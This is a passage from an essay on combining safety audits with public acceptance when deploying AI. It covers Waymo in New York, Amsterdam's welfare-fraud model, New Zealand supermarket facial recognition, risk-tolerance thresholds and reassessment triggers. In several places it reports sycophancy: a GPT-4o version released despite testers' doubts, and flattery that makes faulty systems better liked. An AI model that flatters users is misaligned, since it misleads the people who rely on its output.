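1. What description did people approve of? Find the wording and list the facts in it, such as "a social worker checks every summary". For each fact, ask for recent evidence from the place where the system is in use. For a human check, this means the share of drafts that staff review and the share of planted errors they catch.
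2. Would the figure have been lower if the system had made twice as many mistakes? If people neither saw an error rate nor had any way to notice errors, it would not, and the figure is no evidence of accuracy.
3. Could the fault itself make people like the system more? Flattery does this, and so does a draft so fluent that nobody bothers to check it. In such cases, look for a measure that doesn't depend on whether users are pleased.
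4. Who had no chance to answer? Compare the people asked with the people the system affects, including those who refused to use it and those whom staff thought it unsuitable for.
5. What did the issuer of any seal or certificate examine? It may have been the company, an earlier version of the product, or an average across many customers. Ask whether the system could have failed, and what uses the auditor ruled out.
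6. Who had doubts, and what did the organisation do about them? OpenAI's testers had doubts before the release, and Nesta's panels attached conditions to their approval. Each condition should have a named person who is responsible for meeting it and a date by which they will report back.

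## When refusal stops a system that passes its tests

Approval can hide an unsafe system, and refusal can stop a safe one. Whether a particular refusal is a mistake depends on the reasons for it. Suppose a hospital's triage tool passes its audit and a patients' group opposes it anyway. The group could have any of these grounds:

- a mistaken view of the risk: members think the tool misses one urgent case in ten, though careful tests put the figure at one in a hundred;
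- a risk the audit did not cover: the auditor tested the tool on daytime patients, and members know that many people who arrive at 3 a.m. are drunk or can't speak English;
- an objection that isn't about safety: members don't want a supplier to profit from their records, or think that a nurse should be the one to judge a frightened person.

If an objection rests on a mistake, better information may resolve it. If it identifies a risk the audit left out, it is useful to the hospital and calls for more testing. If it isn't about safety, no test result can answer it, so the hospital has to change the arrangement or argue that the benefits justify it.

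One way to find out why people object is to ask whether they would still object if the tool never made a mistake. The answers need careful interpretation, because people often have several reasons at once and may present one as another. A union that fears for its members' jobs may talk about safety because officials listen to safety arguments. A company may treat every objection as ignorance because a leaflet is the cheapest response.

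### Why lay people and experts disagree about risk

Psychologists have studied this disagreement since the 1970s. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on their benefits, risks and nine other characteristics, such as whether people choose the risk and can control it. People would accept more risk from an activity if it brought larger benefits, or if it was voluntary, familiar or under their control.

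Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) compared how lay people and experts ranked the risks of 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year. The lay people could estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked, but their risk ratings depended more on how much they dreaded a hazard, how catastrophic it could be, and how new and poorly understood it was.

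A lay person and an expert may agree about the expected number of deaths and still disagree about the risk. Slovic concluded that lay people sometimes lack information, but that their idea of risk is richer and includes legitimate concerns that expert assessments usually omit. For example, all the cars in a driverless taxi fleet run similar software, so one fault or one hacker could affect thousands of them on the same day, which doesn't happen with human drivers. Millions of miles of ordinary driving are weak evidence about the chance of such an event.

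Dread can also make people less safe. Someone who is afraid of flying may drive instead, which is more dangerous over the same distance. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that governments which follow public fears will spend heavily on small, vivid risks and neglect larger ones. His argument is strong where the public misjudges the size of the risks, but weaker where people know the size and also care about something else.

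In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) apply the case for lay judgement to AI, objecting that risk management relies on experts and favours errors that are easy to count. They surveyed 488 Germans about using AI for legal advice and for settling disputes, and found that people could name many kinds of risks and benefits and weigh them against each other. This shows that the public can add to an auditor's list of risks, though not that the added risks are likely. They also cite a finding that people who know more about AI tend to underestimate its risks, so an assessor shouldn't assume that the better-informed side is right.

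### Driverless taxis in New York

According to Popa's *New York City has defeated Waymo* (2026), Google's sister company Waymo runs driverless taxis in ten American cities but not in New York. Several studies have compared its crashes per mile with those of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two by Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises one that used insurance claims.

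| Comparison with human drivers | Waymo miles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury; 55% fewer crashes reported to police |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 92% fewer claims for injury; 88% fewer for damage to property |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87–99%) |

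The 96% covers only the type of crash in which Waymo's advantage was largest. The confidence interval accounts for chance, but not for any bias in how the researchers chose the human drivers for comparison.

Evidence from a sceptic points the same way. In July 2026, a Hunter College team led by Sam Schwartz, a former New York traffic commissioner, reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's taxis and other for-hire vehicles. *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026) describes how the team retracted the report after Waymo found serious flaws in it. The revised version found that Waymo's cars had 62% fewer injury crashes than for-hire vehicles, and 87% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Schwartz is a leading critic of driverless cars and has co-written a novel in which terrorists hijack them, so the team had no obvious reason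 to flatter Waymo. Anyone who read only the first version got a mistaken view of the risk from experts.

In a 2025 survey by AAA, an American motoring organisation, about six in ten US drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and 13% would trust one. But people can be afraid to ride in these vehicles without wanting to keep them off the road, and fear was not the main reason New York's proposal failed.

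Governor Kathy Hochul's plan would have let places such as Buffalo and Albany opt into driverless pilots and charged each company $1 million. In February 2026 she cut it from her budget before legislators could formally consider it, citing opposition from "stakeholders, including in the legislature". *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) attributes the withdrawal to an alliance of labour unions, safety advocates and an Uber-backed drivers' guild. By September, Waymo's permit to test with a human at the wheel in New York City had expired, and no company had approval for driverless service anywhere in the state. Massachusetts dropped a similar measure after a union representing more than 70,000 app drivers objected (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*).

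Most of this opposition is about jobs. A taxi driver can rationally oppose a safer taxi that puts them out of work. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, compares AI with the trade deals of the 1990s, whose gains were spread across whole countries while the losses fell on particular communities. In New York, each passenger would gain a little safety, but some drivers would lose their living. Blind passengers might gain more than most, since human drivers sometimes turn away people with guide dogs.

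The cost of delay in injuries is easy to estimate roughly. Suppose that the decision delays by one year a service that would drive 20 million miles a year. This would be a modest service, since Waymo's total rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of December 2025 to 200 million in February 2026. Suppose also that:

- human-driven taxis would otherwise drive the same 20 million miles;
- they have 3 injury crashes per million miles, close to the human rate of 2.8 that Kusano and colleagues used in 2024;
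- Waymo's cars have 62% fewer, as in the revised Hunter College report.

The delay then causes 20 × 3 × 0.62 ≈ 37 extra injury crashes, most of them probably minor. Doubling the mileage would double the figure.

The assumption that robotaxis only replace human-driven cars matters most. Suppose half of the 20 million miles are trips people would otherwise have made by train, or not at all. The service then prevents 10 × 3 = 30 crashes by human drivers but has 20 × 3 × 0.38 ≈ 23 of its own, a net saving of only 7. If less than 38% of its mileage replaced human driving, it would add injuries. Schwartz worries that robotaxis will fill the streets with extra cars, as Uber did, so this is a real possibility in New York.

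Some objectors also raise risks that the crash comparisons don't cover. Waymo's miles up to the end of 2025 came from San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, where it hardly ever snows, while Buffalo is one of the snowiest cities in the country. In Austin, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses that were loading, and federal regulators are investigating a case in which one hit a child near a Californian school. A system can have a low average crash rate and still behave dangerously in uncommon situations. Waymo's record is also weak evidence about the safety of its competitors, one of which, Cruise, lost its Californian permits in 2023.

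New York's refusal therefore probably means more injuries, though the number is uncertain and could be small. Organised groups did most of the blocking, and some of them, like Uber, had commercial reasons, so the refusal isn't good evidence that a frightened public blocked a safe technology. Waymo now funds a coalition of well-known New Yorkers to argue the other side, which doesn't measure public opinion either. The governor's plan would have let Buffalo and Albany accept or refuse for themselves, but it was cut, so nobody found out what their residents wanted.

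### Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

The people who objected to Amsterdam's Smart Check model had a better case than the city's advisers thought. The city began designing the model in 2019 to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and sometimes visit homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations of applicants find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real errors among them.

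Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained the model and its test results. Their story, Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), shows that the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, did not approve it. The city first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and should end. It argued that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

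The 3% argument has force because screening for a rare problem produces many false alarms. If 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, a model that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 24 fraudulent applications and 97 others. About four in five of the people it flags would be innocent of fraud. The city could fairly have replied that Smart Check looked for incorrect applications in general, which are more common than fraud.

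The council objected before there were any test results to dispute. The city first tested the model for bias in May 2022, using applications from the previous year, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version.

| First version of the model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
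|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks unfair to non-Dutch people in the second row and unfair to Dutch people in the third. If the groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, no correction can make all these measures equal at once. The city chose to equalise the second row because needless investigations harm the people investigated, and it wanted to spread that harm evenly. This was a reasonable moral choice, but welfare recipients had as much right to an opinion on it as data scientists.

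To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people whose applications had needed investigation, it gave those with Western nationalities more weight and those with non-Western nationalities less. Among people whose applications had been in order, it did the reverse. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged applicants from the two nationality groups about equally often. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at choosing applications to investigate. According to *Researchworthiness*, the City of Amsterdam's public register entry for the model, it treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

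The city then ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications for a few months in 2023. The aim was to flag fewer people, but the model flagged more than before. It was also no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. In late November 2023 the alderman in charge stopped the pilot.

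The model failed partly because its threshold for flagging someone was probably too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If, hypothetically, the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, the gap of 2.2 points would have a margin of error of about 3 points. The project's manager wanted another year of testing, which might have shown whether the bias was real but would have harmed the people the model wrongly flagged in the meantime.

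The council was right that the city should not rely on the model, but it did not foresee how the model would fail. Its members feared discrimination against vulnerable people, whereas the pilot's clearest result was that the model didn't work well enough to justify its use. The city dropped some variables, including age, in response to the council's comments, but continued the project. The summary of Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with "valuable input" and doesn't mention that it had asked the city to stop.

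After stopping the model, the city went back to an unfair process. Its own tests had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other people, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process was discriminatory, and said the council had always thought so. People could oppose the model and also want the old process to change, but the city only stopped the model.

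### Facial recognition in New Zealand supermarkets

The supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island tried facial recognition in 25 New Zealand stores from February to September 2024. Cameras compared each shopper's face with a watchlist of people who had behaved violently or otherwise harmfully in that store. If the software found a match, two trained staff had to confirm it before anyone acted. People objected, but the company went ahead, so the case shows what happens to objections that fail to stop a system.

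The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) found that the facial recognition trial complied with the Privacy Act and reduced serious violent incidents. The system scanned almost 226 million faces, including repeat visits, and deleted 99.999% of them within a minute. Staff confirmed only 1,208 of its 1,742 alerts, which suggests that the human check mattered.

Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) reports an estimated 16% reduction in serious harm during the trial, or about 115 incidents prevented. By July 2026 the total prevented had reached 369, a 13% reduction over the whole period. That is about 16 incidents prevented a month during the trial and 12 a month afterwards. The deterrent effect may have weakened, but the estimates are too rough to be sure.

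Foodstuffs paid the outside analytics firm that made these estimates, and the comparison was weaker than planned. According to Sagen's critical article *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, which cites the full inquiry report, the stores without cameras stopped reporting regularly. The evaluators then had to compare changes over time in stores that had not been randomly assigned. Managers who volunteer for a safety trial may also improve safety in other ways, which could account for some of the 16%.

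The number of mistakes is uncertain too. RNZ's *Privacy inquiry into supermarket use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports that staff approached nine people whom the system had misidentified, and asked two of them to leave. Sagen counts up to 117 possible failures of the checking process. In 13 of these, staff probably skipped the check or found out later that they had the wrong person. In the other 104, the stores' notes were too poor to show what had happened. Sagen goes too far in calling all 117 failures, but the poor notes are not evidence that staff checked properly. The system prevented about 13 serious incidents for each person wrongly approached on the lowest count of mistakes, and about one on the highest.

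Even the better ratio would not show that the system is fair, because its benefits and mistakes affect different people. Staff and shoppers are safer, but someone buying groceries may have to prove that they are not a thief. Laboratory tests by an American government agency had rated the software as highly accurate, but its developers had not trained it on New Zealand's population, and the Commissioner could not be confident that it works equally well for Māori and Pacific people. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* reports that the company had gathered no evidence on whether its use was racially discriminatory. The critics had therefore identified a risk that neither the laboratory nor the trial had tested. Nine known errors would have been too few to measure a difference between ethnic groups, so the company would have had to test the software on a large sample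 of New Zealanders.

Privacy is a separate objection that better accuracy wouldn't answer. The system scanned about 187,000 faces for every match staff confirmed. The Commissioner accepted this because the stores deleted the images quickly, but insisted on improvements before Foodstuffs made the system permanent. This was a considered judgement by an independent regulator, although the Commissioner had recommended the trial. Someone who thinks a shop shouldn't scan people at all could accept every finding in the report and still object.

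Sagen cites an in-store survey by Foodstuffs in which a majority of customers broadly supported the company's use of facial recognition. But the inquiry also reported that most people would in principle prefer more security staff, and that only 67% of customers surveyed knew their store was using the technology. Foodstuffs could quote the support accurately and leave out that people preferred another option. Shoppers who refuse may also have nowhere else to go, since two companies dominate the market. In December 2026, News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026) reported that Woolworths, the other company, had begun its own trial in two stores after a 360% rise in incidents involving weapons over four years.

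Foodstuffs says that extra security could not identify repeat offenders before they caused more harm. That may be true, but its trial did not compare cameras with guards. A chain could randomly choose some stores to get cameras and others to spend the same amount on extra guards, then compare assaults, wrongful approaches and customers' opinions. This would also show whether the customers who preferred guards would have been safer with them.

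## Combining the two results into one decision

Suppose the hospital's triage tool passes its audit but a patients' panel rejects it, or the panel approves it but it fails the audit. The hospital should choose a rule for such cases before it sees the results. Otherwise, it will be tempted to pick whichever rule gives the answer it wants.

### Four possible rules

The strictest rule is that a system must pass both. The best-known proposal of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), which has more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is both broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in".

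Requiring a system to pass both the social licence assessment and the safety audit means that public approval can't excuse a failed audit, and a passed audit can't excuse public refusal. The main objection is that this rule can block a system indefinitely. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports the argument that followed the statement. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, said he would have kept quiet about a call never to build superintelligence. He objected to the "until proven safe" condition because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of making a demand before working out the details, but it doesn't answer Ball's objection. A ban that ends when somebody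 shows the work is safe has to allow the research that would show it. A hospital can test a triage tool on last year's records, where it can't hurt anyone, but it is much less clear what the equivalent would be for superintelligence.

At the other extreme, either a favourable social licence assessment or a successful safety audit could be enough to deploy a system. Few people would defend this rule in general, but OpenAI came close when it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o because users liked it, despite its expert testers' doubts. The rule is reasonable where people choose a tool for themselves and bear the consequences. For example, an adult can use an unaudited app to translate a menu, and a well-tested spell-checker can be released without convening a panel.

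A third possibility is to test for safety first and then ask for consent. Britain is setting up something like this for driverless taxis. The national government decides whether a car can drive itself safely and legally, and an operator that wants to run it as a taxi also needs the consent of the local licensing authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) lists matters relevant to consent, including congestion, accessibility and how the cars behave around emergency services. Testing first saves people from debating a system that doesn't work and lets them see the test results before they decide. However, the list also includes road danger, which the national test covers, so a local authority could judge safety a second time with less information.

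Finally, public acceptance could set the threshold for the audit. The public says what kinds of risk it will tolerate, and how much, and the auditor checks whether the system stays within those limits. This spares panel members from judging software and auditors from making moral decisions. But someone has to turn public opinion into a number, which is difficult.

### One hundred systems

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Of 100 AI systems, 20 are unsafe. An audit fails 80% of the unsafe systems and 10% of the safe ones. A public panel rejects 40% of the unsafe systems and 25% of the safe ones. Within each group, the panel's judgements are independent of the auditor's, so it rejects 40% of the unsafe systems that passed the audit and 40% of those that failed.

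The audit passes 20 × 0.2 = 4 unsafe systems and 80 × 0.9 = 72 safe ones. If a system needs both approvals, 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 unsafe and 72 × 0.75 = 54 safe systems are approved. If either approval is enough, a system is rejected only when both reject it, so 20 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.4) = 13.6 unsafe and 80 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.25) = 78 safe systems are approved.

| Rule | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems approved | Unsafe share of those approved |
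|---|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | 4 | 72 | 5% |
| Panel alone | 12 | 60 | 17% |
| Both required | 2.4 | 54 | 4% |
| Either sufficient | 13.6 | 78 | 15% |

Adding the panel to the audit stops 1.6 more unsafe systems and 18 more safe ones. This is worthwhile only if an unsafe system does more than 11 times as much harm as a safe one does good. That could easily be true of software that controls a chemical plant, but probably isn't of software that schedules meetings.

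If the only aim is to catch unsafe systems, a second, independent audit as good as the first would do much better. It would leave 0.8 unsafe systems and 64.8 safe ones, rejecting about two safe systems for each extra unsafe one it stopped. In practice, the second auditor would probably use similar tests and miss many of the same faults.

The panel's independence matters just as much. If its members know nothing about a system's safety except the audit result, and follow it, then requiring both approvals lets through 4 unsafe and 72 safe systems, the same as the audit alone. The deployer can advertise two approvals, but the second adds no information. If instead the 8 unsafe systems that the panel rejects include the 4 that the audit missed, no unsafe system gets through. So a panel is most useful when the organisers tell it what the auditor didn't test and ask about that.

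The example treats all unsafe systems as equally dangerous and every rejection as final, although a developer can fix a system and try again. More importantly, it counts the panel's rejections of safe systems as mistakes, which is correct only if a refusal is meant as a judgement about safety.

### Refusal as evidence or as a right

Some people value public refusal as evidence of risk. Sunstein, who warns governments against following public fears, thinks it is often weak evidence. Kieslich and colleagues think it can reveal risks that companies' own audits overlook. On both views, refusal matters because of the reasons behind it, so it counts for little once someone has investigated those reasons and found no risk.

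Others think that people who would bear a risk may turn it down even if the experts are right about its size. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, took a similar view in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). It held that the final judgement on whether a risk is tolerable belongs to the people who have to bear it and not to experts alone, and that refusing one is "quite reasonable" for anyone who has first found out what is known about it. The Statement on Superintelligence also fits this view, because it lists public buy-in separately from scientific consensus on safety. The Amsterdam Participation Council's appeal to fundamental rights fits it too. If such people have a right to refuse, respecting that right means going without the 18 safe systems in the example.

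Medicine gives the clearest support for a right to refuse. A patient may turn down an operation that is almost certain to succeed, and the surgeon can't overrule them for misjudging the odds. But a patient decides mainly about their own body, whereas a city that refuses driverless taxis also decides for blind passengers who want them. HSE reasoned that no individual can settle how society regulates a risk, because some people bear more of the risk and others get more of the benefit. It concluded that the decision has to come "by public discussion and through our representative institutions and legal processes".

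The panel's 100 members can refuse an AI system for themselves, but the rest of the population didn't choose them and hasn't authorised them to refuse for everyone. Their vote is evidence of what the public would say if it had the same information. Where one person can opt out without affecting others, as when a client asks a social worker to take notes by hand, the deployer should allow it whatever the panel thinks. Where opting out is impossible, as with a camera at the only supermarket in town, a publicly accountable body should make the decision and respond publicly to the panel's reasons.

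### How much risk is tolerable

An audit can measure a triage tool's error rate but can't show whether that rate is tolerable. That depends on what happens to the patients affected, what everyone gains from the tool, and how the people at risk weigh the two.

Many AI developers decide alone how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one leading developer 0% for consulting the public or regulators about this and 50% for how well it defines the thresholds it chose for itself.

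HSE faced the same question about nuclear power. In 1986, after a public inquiry into a new power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, based on public opinion. The resulting framework, which HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended to other industries, divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever their benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Risks in the bottom region are "broadly acceptable", and the regulator would not usually ask for further action. Risks in between are tolerable if people get something worthwhile in return and the operator keeps reducing them as far as is reasonably practicable.

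HSE set the upper limit for the risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. It considers a risk below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. HSE calls these figures guidelines, and they rest partly on political judgement. For instance, its limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 people or more is based on the case of a group of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports on the plants, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

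That limit gives some idea of how far superintelligence is from an ordinary standard of safety. MIT Sloan reports that experts put the chance of several catastrophic outcomes from AI at around 10%. Even spread over twenty years, a 10% chance is about 1 in 200 a year, or 25 times HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50. The estimates are opinions, and HSE designed its limit for industrial sites. But the risk would still be over the limit if the experts had overestimated it by a factor of ten.

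A low average risk isn't enough to show that a system is acceptable. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the British public a year, a risk that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) classes as broadly acceptable. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords were saving money on safety checks and endangering their tenants. An AI triage tool that makes few errors could also warrant enforcement action if nearly all of those errors affected one group.

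### Asking people for a number

Researchers have tried to get thresholds directly from the public. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, surveyed 1,048 people in South Korea and China. Each person rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, from "never accept" to "fully accept". Half, chosen at random, rated these as the risks of human driving, and the other half as the risks of self-driving cars. The researchers then worked out how rare deaths would have to be in each case for a given share of people to accept the risk. For the same share to accept them, self-driving cars had to be about five times as safe as human drivers.

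This does not mean that a regulator should write "five times" into law. Half of the South Koreans would accept human driving only if it killed no more than about 1 person in 100,000 a year, but the actual figure was 8.5. People evidently put up with more risk than they call acceptable, which is the distinction HSE drew. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), the source of the Chinese data, also proposed two standards. Cars four to five times as safe as human drivers would be tolerable, but half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

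The multiple may also partly reflect distrust. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues told 292 Chinese students that a taxi was exactly as safe as the average human driver. Students were less willing to accept the risk if the taxi drove itself, and lower trust accounted for the difference better than fear did. If distrust does raise the multiple, independent checks that people trust might narrow the gap without any change to the cars.

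Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a survey in which 36.8% of people would use a car that just met this standard. The share rose to 56.5% for a slightly safer car and to about three-quarters for a much safer one. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six government-commissioned workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Participants moderately supported the standard once they understood that it required better than average driving. They wanted the government to set it and independent bodies to check it, and they distrusted information from manufacturers.

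In June 2026, the government proposed to keep the "careful and competent" standard. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) argues that nobody has defined or can measure a higher standard, and that one would go beyond the draft international rules and delay cars that could save lives. These are good reasons, though the survey suggests that the lower standard will lose some public support. The wording is also a problem. When workshop participants considered particular accidents, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. Someone who endorses the phrase may therefore be picturing almost no crashes, which isn't what the government means. The researchers recommended adding concrete, measurable criteria.

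Some conditions can't be expressed as a number. Participants in a study by Kieslich and colleagues read about a tenant and a landlord who each get legal advice from an AI and then go to court, where another AI settles their dispute without a human judge. Asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks, participants varied widely in their opinions but gave the two uses almost the same average rating, 3.29 out of 5 for the advice and 3.28 for the settlement. EU law, however, treats only the AI in court as high-risk.

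Respondents mentioned errors more often than any other risk for both uses. An auditor can measure errors, and the public could set a limit on them. For the AI in court, the next most common worry was the lack of a human element, which a low error rate would not resolve. Kieslich and colleagues think broad agreement on legal AI is unlikely for now, so courts and advice services should offer it only alongside people.

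### An order of work

A deployer could combine the best parts of these rules by working in three steps.

The technical facts should come first, because without them a panel can only judge the developer's description. The auditor tests the tool in its place of use and reports what kinds of error it makes, how often, and for whom, next to the same figures for the existing process. At this stage, the only pass mark is the legal minimum.

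Deliberation comes next, while the deployer can still change or abandon the tool. Just over half of people in Nesta's polling wanted consultation at this stage. The panel sees the test results and a list of what the auditor did not test. It should include people the tool will affect and report their views separately. It then states what conditions would make the tool tolerable, and whether any objections would remain if the tool met them.

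The deployer then turns the conditions into requirements that an auditor can test. For the triage tool, the result might look like this:

| What the panel wants | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|
| A nurse looks at everyone the tool marks as routine | How many of these patients a nurse sees within 15 minutes, and how many planted errors the nurses catch |
| The tool works as well at night as in the day | The error rate for patients who arrive after midnight, from a sample large enough to detect a difference |
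| Patients can ask for a person instead | Whether staff agree to test requests, and how long those patients wait |
| The supplier doesn't profit from patients' records | What data leaves the hospital, and what the contract allows |
| No machine ranks frightened people | Nothing. The hospital's board has to decide, and publish its reasons |

The auditor then needs to test again on new cases. A pass mark is trustworthy only if the panel chooses it before seeing the results, but the panel can't choose a sensible one without knowing roughly what is achievable. Two rounds of testing solve this, because the panel can use the first results to choose the pass mark and the auditor can use the second to check whether the tool meets it.

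A panel should be able to tighten the legal or professional minimum but not relax it. If it likes the tool enough to tolerate more missed emergencies, the patients harmed by that decision probably won't be on the panel.

### Whether it is worth the cost and delay

The panel itself is fairly cheap. At Nesta's rates, the 137 people who judged Magic Notes received about £10,000 to £12,000 in total, though staff, experts and videos cost extra. Checking another 300 cases at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours. One small hospital might struggle to pay for this, but fifty hospitals that buy the same tool could share a panel.

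Delay can do more harm, because a good tool helps nobody until it is deployed. Suppose a hospital sees 10,000 urgent patients a year and its nurses wrongly mark 3% of them as routine. There is an 80% chance that the tool is good and would cut this to 2%, and a 20% chance that it is bad and would raise it to 6%. The extra work takes three months and catches four out of five bad tools.

If the tool is good, a three-month delay means 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 25 more patients wrongly marked as routine. There is an 80% chance that it is good, so the expected number is 20. A bad tool would wrongly mark 300 extra patients a year. There is a 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% chance that the tool is bad and the extra work stops it, which prevents an expected 48 errors for each year the problem would have gone unnoticed. The delay therefore prevents more errors than it causes if a bad tool would go unnoticed for more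 than about five months. Counting good tools that the process wrongly rejects would lengthen this break-even time.

The case for working in this order is strongest where errors are hard to see, as in triage, care assessments and hiring. It is weak for a tool whose mistakes are obvious within a week and easy to undo, for which a short test, a clear notice and a way to opt out would probably be enough. Most of the safety benefit in the calculation comes from testing, and the hospital can limit the delay that deliberation adds by recruiting the panel during the first tests.

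A hospital can reasonably use another hospital's panel findings on whether patients want the option of dealing with a human, since people in both places are likely to have similar reasons. Before using the other hospital's error rates, or its evidence that nurses actually carry out their checks, it needs to show that its own patients and night shifts are similar.

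## Keeping both assessments valid after deployment

A hospital that relies on its own results from last year has much the same problem as one that relies on another hospital's, because the tool, the staff and public opinion may all have changed since then.

An assessment's validity conditions are the facts that must stay true for its result to keep its meaning, and they differ between the two assessments. If the supplier of a council's AI note-taker replaces the language model, the error rate may change overnight, though few residents will have a view on the swap. If social workers stop asking permission to record, the notes will be as accurate as before, but residents approved of recording with permission. Acceptance can also collapse even if the tool has not changed, for example after news that another council's software invented an allegation of abuse. Careless checking of the notes undermines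 both results, because the auditor measured errors in checked notes and the public approved of checked notes. It is also the easiest change to miss, because it happens gradually and nobody decides on it.

### Renewal triggers in the two labels

In Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), which covers Consult, and again in the report on Magic Notes, Nesta says that significant changes to the technology or to how people use it will require a new assessment. It gives three examples:

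- removing human verification and approval of the AI's output;
- extending the tool to make recommendations, such as whether someone is eligible for care;
- technical changes that worsen accuracy, bias, privacy, environmental impact or vulnerability to manipulation.

After a significant change, the developer should reassess all the risks and "secure renewed public acceptance". Neither statement includes an expiry date or names anyone to decide whether a change is significant. In practice, the developer will probably decide, and it is also the one that would have to repeat the process.

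The trigger for technical changes applies only if the tool gets worse, which nobody will know without testing it. Both developers can change the underlying model. The Incubator for AI describes its tools as "model agnostic" and says it may switch models because of price, performance or environmental impact. Beam was already using different models for different councils. Nesta advised the Incubator to re-evaluate performance and risks if it switched, but this was only a recommendation. A developer could therefore replace the model, skip the test and truthfully say that it knew of no fall in accuracy. A model can also change while keeping the same name, as GPT-4o did when OpenAI's update made it sycophantic.

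Nesta had some reason not to require a new public assessment after every model change. If each change required another 18 workshops, developers would either keep outdated models or give up on the label. A switch away from OpenAI might also make Consult more acceptable to some people. A better rule would require a technical retest after every model change, and a new panel only if the tool fails the retest or the change affects something the public cared about.

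The other triggers also leave gaps. If a team checks only one draft in ten, the public's main condition is no longer met. But the trigger for removing human verification doesn't apply, because the official procedure still requires the checks. New features can also be hard to classify. In its response to the Magic Notes panel, Beam said it had built a feature that links summaries to council policies and national guidance, so that an assessment can refer to them. A note that sets a person's needs beside the council's rules could influence the eligibility decision without recommending an outcome, and the public might want a say in that.

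### Surveillance audits and substantial modification

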